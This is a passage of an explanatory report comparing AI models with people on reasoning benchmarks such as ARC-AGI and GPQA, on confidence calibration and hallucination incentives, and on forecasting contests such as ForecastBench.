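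GPT-6.2 scores slightly below the official human score on ARC-AGI-2, but it solves nearly twice as many puzzles as the average person tested.

Models also score higher when one success in several tries is enough. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models all scored 100% under this rule in Google DeepMind's test of easy prompts. If people get credit for a panel's best efforts, a fair comparison would give a model several attempts as well.

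### ARC-AGI-3 and the median player

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that about ten members of the public tried each game once at a testing centre in San Francisco. Staff prompted people to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The designers again kept only games that at least two people had completed.

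This time the score also depends on efficiency. For each level, the researchers rank the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and use the middle person as the human reference. With four or five finishers, that is the third best. A model's score on the level is then

(reference person's actions / model's actions)²

with a cap a little above 100%. If the reference person needed 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and a level that the model doesn't finish scores zero.

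The reference used to be the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the reference changed because one person's lucky early choice could set a standard that later players had no way to match.

The new reference leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, so it does not represent the typical individual. In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who played one game completed it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. The private games, which count towards the official scores, are harder. Some people may have given up, since the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the time limit. Either way, a randomly chosen tester would probably score far below 100%.

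A model that matches the human reference on ARC-AGI-3 has therefore done better than the average tester. When the benchmark launched, the leading models scored 0.5% or less. Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 almost 98%.

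These scores depend on what the model can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. Another set-up, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves, raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The gap remains in newer models. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports standard set-up scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest. OpenAI had complained about this limit on memory earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), arguing that agents do best when they remember what they have done.

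OpenAI has a good point when the comparison is with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago and would presumably do much worse if they couldn't. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up for a different purpose, to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Even 70.3% is probably above the average tester's score, because someone who completes only three levels of a five-level game can get at most 40% for it.

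Efficiency is still a limited measure of reasoning. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns against defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency, which would be like defining good logic as the median answer in a psychology experiment. A right answer can also come from a wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined this possibility in models and people on similar puzzles.

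### Easy tests, hard tests and the average person

SimpleBench and the ARC tests are unusual because their designers looked for questions that people could answer and models couldn't. Models beat non-specialists on the vast majority of text-based tests, according to SimpleBench's introduction.

GPQA has the opposite design. Its science questions are meant to be very hard even for a clever person with a search engine. Skilled outsiders scored about 34% and specialists 65%. By April 2026, CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks* listed Gemini 3 Pro at 91.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.3%, far above both groups.

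GPQA's human scores also vary by source. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists 21.9% for skilled outsiders on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question version. For specialists, it lists 81.2% in one study and 69.7% in another, for which OpenAI recruited the participants. The questions have four options, so the outsiders scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A likely explanation is that the Diamond questions were chosen from a larger set partly because specialists had answered them correctly and most outsiders had not. Selecting questions this way lowers the outsiders' score and raises the specialists', just as the two-solver rule guaranteed 100% on ARC-AGI-2.

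The lab's collection of human scores shows how much the average person's result depends on the test:

| Test | Who took it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| VPCT (visual physics) | Three volunteers | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | Randomly chosen people | 92% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | Crowd workers who had passed practice questions | 88.4% |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) | Nine non-specialists | 83.7% |
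| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | Crowd workers | 34.5% |

MMLU questions also have four options, so the crowd workers scored less than 10 points above chance. A model that scored 60% on each test would be below the average person on the first four and well above on the last.

Neither kind of test samples the questions people typically ask chatbots. Designers who want to expose models' weaknesses choose questions that the average person answers well, while those who want to measure expert knowledge choose questions that the average person answers badly. Anyone who cites a model's lead on one test as evidence of general reliability is therefore relying on the designer's choice of questions.

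### Human groups and models on one scale

One way around this is to combine many tests. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, adapted a method that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had developed to compare models that had never taken the same tests. The method assigns each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, and fits both to the recorded scores. The lab added groups of people as if they were extra models. It then drew a line through the best models' scores over time to estimate when they had passed, or would pass, each group.

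| Group | Capability | When models pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (crowd workers and other non-specialists) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (for example, a doctoral student from another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performer (for example, a Fields Medal mathematician) | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

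GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, at 2.81, so the forecast for top performers did not account for 2026 models. The forecast now looks too slow, at least for mathematics. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the subject, that a mathematician produced with Claude.

The lab got a sensible-looking order of the human groups only after removing eight of the 38 tests, including SimpleBench and ARC-AGI. With all 38 included, the average human was rated more capable than the domain experts, because the groups had taken different tests. Non-specialists had mostly taken common-sense tests, which the method rated as difficult because models did badly on them, so a good score there gave non-specialists a high capability number. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests and done badly.

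The lab tried to fix this by assuming that experts would score 100% on any test where average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups then moved back above the average human, which suggests that missing data caused much of the problem. But the average human's score was still higher than the lab thought plausible, probably because the hardest tests had no scores for ordinary people.

Even the main results rest on little evidence. Most groups have only two to four scores, from studies that differed in pay, time limits and access to tools. One of the scores for skilled generalists, 40% on the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH, comes from a single computer science student.

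The method also assumes that one number can describe how capable someone is. This works acceptably for people, since someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can nearly always answer a simple question about time or space. Models often don't fit this pattern, so the lab is working on a version with several scales.

Until then, the date on which AI overtook the average person depends on which tests count. On the 30 tests the lab kept, mostly technical and scientific, AI did so in December 2022. On SimpleBench, one of the eight it removed, no model passed the human score until September 2026.

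## Experiments comparing the confidence of models and people

Reasoning tests usually measure accuracy, not whether people and models lower their confidence when they are likely to be wrong. People are not very good at this, and on average they are overconfident. In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described what researchers now call the hard-easy effect, in which people become more overconfident as questions get harder but tend to be underconfident on easy ones.

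Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* why the same group can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Harder questions lower accuracy directly, but confidence is a noisy signal, so it falls less. Suppose a group's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy quiz to 55% on a hard one, while its average confidence falls from 85% to 70%. The group is underconfident by 10 points on the easy quiz and overconfident by 15 on the hard one, although its members have not changed. Researchers can therefore make almost anyone look overconfident by choosing hard questions, so a fair comparison between people and models has to give both the same questions.

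### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, as they can in average overconfidence. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

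Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three bins:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 60 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 61–80% | 30 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 41–60% | 10 | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 points. Average overconfidence is only 7 points (83% confidence minus 76% accuracy), because underconfidence in the bottom bin offsets some of the overconfidence at the top.

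ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, it would fall to 7 points in this example. ECE can also be low for a source whose confidence doesn't help show which of its answers are wrong. Ben, the invented quiz-taker who was 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, would have an ECE of zero.

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) distinguish the absolute accuracy of confidence, or calibration, from its relative accuracy, which is whether a person or model is more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right. Some researchers use "calibrated" to mean relative accuracy. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* describes both the experts and the models as calibrated because their more confident answers were right more often, but this doesn't show that answers given with 90% confidence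 were right 90% of the time.

### People and models on the same yes/no questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, compared models directly with members of the public. To get questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, they took facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and derived new ones by logical rules. For example, if Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami, then Murakami was influenced by Brautigan, and if a place is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, then the place is in Japan. This produced 10,000 questions of the form "Is it true that…?". The researchers checked 2,000 by hand for ambiguity and used those to compare the models with people.

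The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person answered ten questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. To decide who won a bonus, a computer drew a random number between 0 and 100%. If the number was below the person's stated confidence, they won only if their answer was right. Otherwise, they won with a probability equal to the number. Overstating or understating confidence could therefore only reduce the chance of winning.

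The main sample contained 545 people and 5,220 answers. The researchers excluded another 43 people who reported confidence below 50% on at least half of their questions. Such low confidence makes little sense on a yes/no question, since anyone who thinks their answer is probably wrong should switch to the other one. Including these 43 people would have lowered average confidence by about 1.5 points and barely changed accuracy.

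Five models answered the same 2,000 questions. Their instructions were to reason step by step and then estimate the probability of being right.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| GPT-o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 points |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 points |
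| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 points |

(Sun and colleagues calculated overconfidence before rounding.)

GPT-4o was about as accurate as people but more than six times as overconfident. GPT-3.5 was less accurate than a coin toss but about as confident as o1, which got more than twice as many questions right.

The averages don't show that the models were more accurate than people when completely certain. At that level of confidence, people were right 81% of the time, against 84% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 and 92% for o1. The models did much worse once their confidence dropped a little. At 90% confidence, the lines that Sun and colleagues fitted to the data imply an accuracy of about 76% for people, 69% for Llama 3.1, 66% for o1 and 58% for GPT-4o. People also used the bottom of the scale far more than the models did. They rated nearly 35% of their answers as 50:50 and got 54% of these right, so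 they were slightly underconfident on those answers.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overestimate how much they know. A person may recognise a name as a Roman emperor's and realise that they know little about Roman history, but the researchers argue that a model has no comparable way of noticing what was missing from its training data.

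Another possibility is that the models squeezed their confidence into the top of the scale. As GPT-4o's confidence fell from 100% to 90%, its accuracy fell by about 26 points, while people's fell by only 5. Someone who knew this could treat "90%" from GPT-4o as a serious warning. Confidence explained slightly more of the variation between right and wrong answers for the three most accurate models (8% to 11%) than for people (5%), although pooling hundreds of people who use the scale differently probably lowers the human figure. The models' confidence therefore matched their actual accuracy much less closely than people's did, and although it was perhaps no worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, that is little help to users who take "90%" at face value.

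People can't easily tell when a model is unsure from their own sense of which questions are hard. In a later experiment on how advice from models affects people, Sun and colleagues used questions from the same pool as the earlier experiment and recorded people's confidence before they saw any advice. People's confidence had a correlation of only 0.082 with the models' confidence, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When a user feels unsure, the model is hardly more likely than usual to be unsure as well.

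### Newer models and the hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues registered their plans in advance, then tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Across all the sets, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easier reading and science questions, a pattern that psychologists have also found in people.

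The effect of difficulty is hard to isolate by comparing a logic puzzle with a science question, because they also differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore designed LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. For example, the model might be told that an American man has reached the age of 25, then asked to guess his age at death and how likely that guess is to be within five years of the truth. Widening the margin to 20 years makes the question much easier, and narrowing it to one year makes it much harder.

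Official US life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess g and a margin of r years, it is

P = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over every age i from g − r to g + r

where S(i) is the chance that the person survives from their current age to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Nobody can do perfectly on such questions. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and a well-calibrated model would say so.

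With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy, which is known as the hard-easy effect. Apart from difficulty, the tasks were fairly similar.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better than ordinary chat models at judging how good their guesses were. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models' guesses were only slightly better, with an average score of 54.2% compared with 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, hardly adjusted its confidence to the difficulty.

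Some of this advantage may come from memory, since the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used another model to check whether responses relied on specific values from the tables. They found strong evidence of this in at least 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. On the questions where these two showed no sign of using the tables, their ECEs were 4 and 7 points, compared with 8 for GPT-4o and 27 for Claude Haiku 3. So memory doesn't explain all of the advantage, but Sonnet 4's lead over the best chat model is small.

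Michael and colleagues didn't test any people, so when they call the models overconfident "like people", they are comparing them with earlier psychological research on other questions. Their study shows that the models' bias follows the same pattern as people's, but it can't show which is larger.

### How far the two studies conflict

Sun and colleagues concluded that models are far more overconfident than people, while Michael and colleagues emphasised the similarity. Both studies included GPT-4o, and its results show how much depends on the task:

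| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | 36% | 86% | 50 points |
| Sun and colleagues' yes/no questions | 68% | 94% | 26 points |
| HaluEval (judging whether a given answer is right) | 52% | 76% | 24 points |
| BoolQ (true/false trivia) | 85% | 93% | 8 points |
| LifeEval | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| SciQ (science) | 97% | 92% | −5 points |
| SAT reading questions | 93% | 79% | −14 points |

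The same model was overconfident by 50 points on one test and underconfident by 14 on another. Sun and colleagues used difficult questions, on which the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence. But difficulty doesn't explain why people were so much less overconfident than GPT-4o, because both answered the same questions with nearly the same accuracy. Sun and colleagues' result therefore still holds for the models they tested.

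Overconfidence also depends on the model's generation. The only reasoning model in Sun and colleagues' study, o1, was the least overconfident of the five. Its successor o3 was underconfident on four of Michael and colleagues' six sets, including the logic puzzles, where it got 97% right with 82% confidence. Reasoning didn't always help, though. On HaluEval, where about half of the answers were false, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average confidence of 96%.

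When Cash and colleagues asked the public and chatbots to predict American football results, ChatGPT-3.5 was better calibrated than people were. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than either paper's title suggests: several models from 2024 and earlier were much more overconfident than ordinary people on unfamiliar, fairly difficult factual reasoning.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, also found that models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did, using three models from 2024. On high-school biology, GPT-4o got 95% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3 points. On chemistry questions written by experts, it got 35% right with an ECE of 49 points. The human figures came from a 2008 study by Don Moore and Paul Healy, whose exact questions were not available, so people and models answered different questions.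 The study is therefore weaker evidence about people than Sun and colleagues' experiment.

Xu and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence depended heavily on how they asked for it. When they asked GPT-4o how many of ten questions it could answer, without asking for the answers, its expected calibration error (ECE) on expert chemistry fell from 49 to 16 points. But the same method raised Llama 3's ECE on college biology, which was easy for it, from 1 to 17, so part of GPT-4o's improvement probably came from the method lowering confidence in general. Asking a model to play an expert or a layman also changed its confidence but left its accuracy about the same.

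### Knowing when to answer

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used a trivia game to test whether people and models can tell when they know enough to answer. A moderator reads out increasingly easy clues to a single answer, and a team can interrupt at any point. Teams try to answer before the other team does, but a wrong answer loses points. Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B) played 93 matches with 243 questions.

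The best human teams beat the models on accuracy and timing. Most other human teams were less accurate than the top models for much of each question, but tended to have a better balance of right and wrong interruptions. In a separate survey of 15 players, people who had the right answer would interrupt more than half the time on most questions, while models with the right answer would do so less than 45% of the time. The models were also typically more likely than people to interrupt with a wrong answer. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% every time.

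Sung and colleagues designed a score that penalises confident errors most heavily when people don't know the answer either. At each clue, the model's confidence counts as positive if its answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The researchers multiply this by 1 − h, where h is the share of the human teams' interruptions so far that were correct. An error made with 90% confidence counts as −0.9 if no human team has answered correctly, but −0.18 if 80% of the teams' interruptions have been right. The idea is that users are less likely to catch an error on a question they couldn't have answered themselves.

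GRACE may not show how models compare with ordinary people, for two reasons. All the players were experienced at a game that rewards good calibration. The questions were also designed to disadvantage models. Their writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence, and were encouraged to include clues that made it confidently wrong. The researchers then used older questions, not written to fool models, to set the point at which each model would interrupt. That could make models interrupt too early in GRACE even if their confidence were a reasonable guide on normal questions.

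### Confidence under challenge

Confidence should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave each model advice from a made-up second model, choosing both the advice and the accuracy they claimed for it, and let the first model answer again. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to each option, not from a percentage in its reply.

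Gemma 3 12B, the Google model studied most closely, made two opposite errors. It changed its mind in 13% of cases when it could see its earlier answer, compared with 33% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence even when the advice contained no information. But when the answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, the model lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Advice that agreed with the hidden answer had roughly the right effect.

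Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so the model should keep its answer, with less confidence. A fall 2.6 times as large would take it to about 36%, and it would switch. Asking "are you sure?" may therefore be a poor way to check a model's answer, since a change of mind can be an overreaction to the challenge. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice, and both it and o1-preview stuck more to answers they could see.

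Kumaran and colleagues compared the models with an ideal reasoner rather than with people, who also tend to favour choices they have already made. The experiment would be hard to repeat with people, because they remember their first answer even if nobody shows it to them.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) later reported a similar favouritism. Models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's own. This may help explain Claude Sonnet 4's result on HaluEval, because Michael and colleagues' prompt told models that the answers they were judging were their own.

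People do seem to have one advantage over models, the ability to adjust their confidence after seeing how they have done. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), Cash and colleagues found across several tasks that models, unlike people, struggled to do this. The survey also describes debates in which models became more certain as they argued, and opponents reached confidence levels that couldn't both be justified.

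### Tests of models from 2026

In one small comparison, the best models of early 2026 were about as well calibrated as the human tester. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and the human tester scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with 25% confidence.

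The human baseline was one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score differed from Gemini's by only 0.002, which is too little to show who is better when it comes from one person on 200 questions. But the volunteer came this close with much lower accuracy, 70.5% against 82.7%, which requires a good sense of which answers are doubtful. (The volunteer's reported scores by category average only 66%.) The result shows that a person can have this sense, but a single volunteer is not enough to show that it is typical.

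Other recent tests have no human scores. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, roughly the same overconfidence as o1 in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the test's standard condition and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that newer models' judgments are more consistent with their stated confidence than older models' were, though consistent judgments can still be wrong.

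Models can predict to some extent which problems they will settle, even among problems that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance on each. The researchers removed 13 after an audit and asked it to attempt the other 87. When a problem it settled was paired with one it didn't, its estimate was higher for the settled problem about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result measures only how well the estimates ranked the problems, so they could still have been too high or too low overall.

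A model's stated confidence may not reflect what that particular model knows. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared the confidence of 20 models on six tests. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they claimed to know the answer. Once the researchers removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed. A model's low confidence may therefore indicate that a question is hard for models in general, but be a poor guide to whether another model would do better. Mathematics looked like an exception, but only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem before stating their confidence.

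None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and only ConfidenceBench compared models with a person, a single volunteer. So they don't establish whether today's best models are better calibrated than the average person.

### Guessing and hallucination

Hallucination is closely related to poor calibration. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models would make some errors even if their training text contained none. A model can learn spelling because it follows consistent patterns, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that has rarely or never seen the date can only guess a plausible one. It could decline to answer instead, but most tests don't reward this.

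Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses p points, and declining earns nothing. A model with confidence c can expect c − p(1 − c) points from answering, which is more than zero only if

c > p / (1 + p)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, is worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. If it loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

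Penalizing wrong answers can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but if each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. OpenAI's explanation of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. It also points out that knowing one's limits can be easier than being accurate. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct.

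People guess under the same incentives, which is why some exams deduct marks for wrong answers. A fair test of whether models hallucinate less than people would therefore have to give both the same questions, freedom to decline, penalty for errors and access to search. The tests described here don't do this. OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison has no human scores, and Michael and colleagues gave HaluEval only to models. Sun and colleagues gave people and models the same questions but made both choose yes or no, so neither could decline.

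ConfidenceBench comes closer to measuring how often people invent answers, because its questions about exact words in books can prompt false recall and anyone unsure could state 25% confidence. But the volunteer could use the internet, and looking up the fifth word of a chapter in a minute is a different task from recalling it. The volunteer's score of 56% on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how often people would invent an answer from memory.

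## Forecasting contests among models, the public and skilled forecasters

Forecasting avoids one problem with quizzes, because nobody knows the answers when people and models make their predictions. Next month's election result can't be in a model's training data, and a person can't look it up. Once the result is known, everyone's forecasts can be scored the same way with the Brier score, which rewards both knowledge and well-judged confidence.

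*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes scoring forecasts of future events as the ideal test, but one that can take months or years. Researchers can save time by asking about events that happened after a model's training ended, but the model may then have access to the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a test of this kind with 177 questions, in which a language model's Brier score of 0.0934 narrowly beat a human crowd's 0.0952. The model won only after a statistical correction that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts, and it may have seen articles written after the events because some search results were wrongly dated.

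### Subject experts and skilled forecasters

The people who know most about a subject are not always the best at forecasting it. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics. He reported in his 2005 book on expert political judgment that they failed to beat simple rules such as extending recent trends, and did little better in their own fields than outside them.

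Some people consistently forecast unusually well. Most people known as superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They count as experts because of their record, and may have no special training in the subject of a question.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared 169 superforecasters and subject specialists with the public on questions about threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.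 A model could have scored a full standard deviation above the public and still been well below the experts.

Individual participants, even the experts, were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

Specialists and superforecasters had similar overall scores, but their accuracy differed by subject. On four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Superforecasters were closer on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Someone who knew only the overall scores would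 have had no reason to prefer either group's forecasts about AI.

The same participants also disagreed about claims that nobody can check yet. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on such long-term risks, so it doesn't help us decide which group to believe.

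### How ForecastBench compares people and models

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which scores the public, superforecasters and AI models. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, describe two types of question:

- Dataset questions come from templates and regularly updated data. One asked whether Wikipedia would still list Summer McIntosh as the holder of a swimming record a month later.
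- Market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting websites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

Each type counts for half of the overall score.

The human forecasts date from July 2024. The researchers recruited 500 members of the public through Prolific and Facebook advertisements, and gave each of them an hour to answer 20 questions and explain their forecasts. The 39 superforecasters also had 20 questions each, but their exercise lasted nine days. About halfway through, they could see and discuss one another's forecasts and answer extra questions. The gap between the groups therefore reflects time and discussion as well as skill.

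On average, 49 members of the public and eight superforecasters answered each question, and each group's median counted as its forecast. The public's score therefore measures the accuracy of a crowd's forecast, which is usually harder to beat than a typical individual's. Suppose three people give an event a 90%, 60% and 20% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.64, an average of 0.27, but their median forecast of 60% scores 0.16. In the existential-risk tournament, median forecasts were more accurate than individual ones by about one standard deviation.

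These were the main results in 2024, where lower scores are better:

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The public came second, only 0.001 ahead of the best model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the public's median on dataset questions and worse on market questions. Since it almost matched the crowd overall, it was very probably better than a typical member. Models may therefore have overtaken the average person as early as 2024, more than a year before the leaderboard showed them clearly ahead of the public.

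The models did worse when a question combined two events, such as a stock market high and a recession. With these questions included, the public scored 0.096 and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130. Nobody had asked people for combined forecasts, so the researchers calculated them by treating the two events as unrelated. If anything, this method understates how well people would have done.

### Scoring people and models on different questions

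Newer models answer new questions, so their raw scores can't be compared with forecasts from 2024. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty.

For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together. AI models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare forecasters who answered different questions. In an invented example where lower scores are better, superforecasters score 0.08 in one round and an old model scores 0.12. In a later round, the old model scores 0.15 and a new model scores 0.10. The superforecasters beat the old model by 0.04 and the new model beat it by 0.05, so the new model ranks first despite its worse raw score. This assumes that the old model hasn't become worse at forecasting as its knowledge ages. To limit this problem, the institute stops using a model to estimate question difficulty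 a year after its training data ends.

For market questions, the market's own error is the measure of difficulty:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's score on the same questions + market's average score on all questions

Dominus (2026) reconstructed the superforecasters' result in *The Copier Line*. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003. The market's average over all questions was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596. The superforecasters also have 521 resolved forecasts on dataset questions, but the 57 market questions make up half of their overall score.

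### From second place to twenty-second

By October 2025 the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 and a perfect score is 0, so superforecasters had closed 68% of that gap and GPT-4.5 had closed 60%.

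The public's forecasts were still the ones from 2024, so the public hadn't got any worse. Its rank also exaggerates the change, because the same model can enter several times with different instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held four of the top ten places in 2024. But several models had now beaten the public's median, which is stronger evidence than beating the average individual.

Superforecasters stayed ahead for several more months. In March 2026 they scored 0.086, and the best two systems, from xAI and Cassi AI, scored 0.103. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, extended the trend and estimated that models would match them in May 2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that people expected it to take longer. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would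 beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

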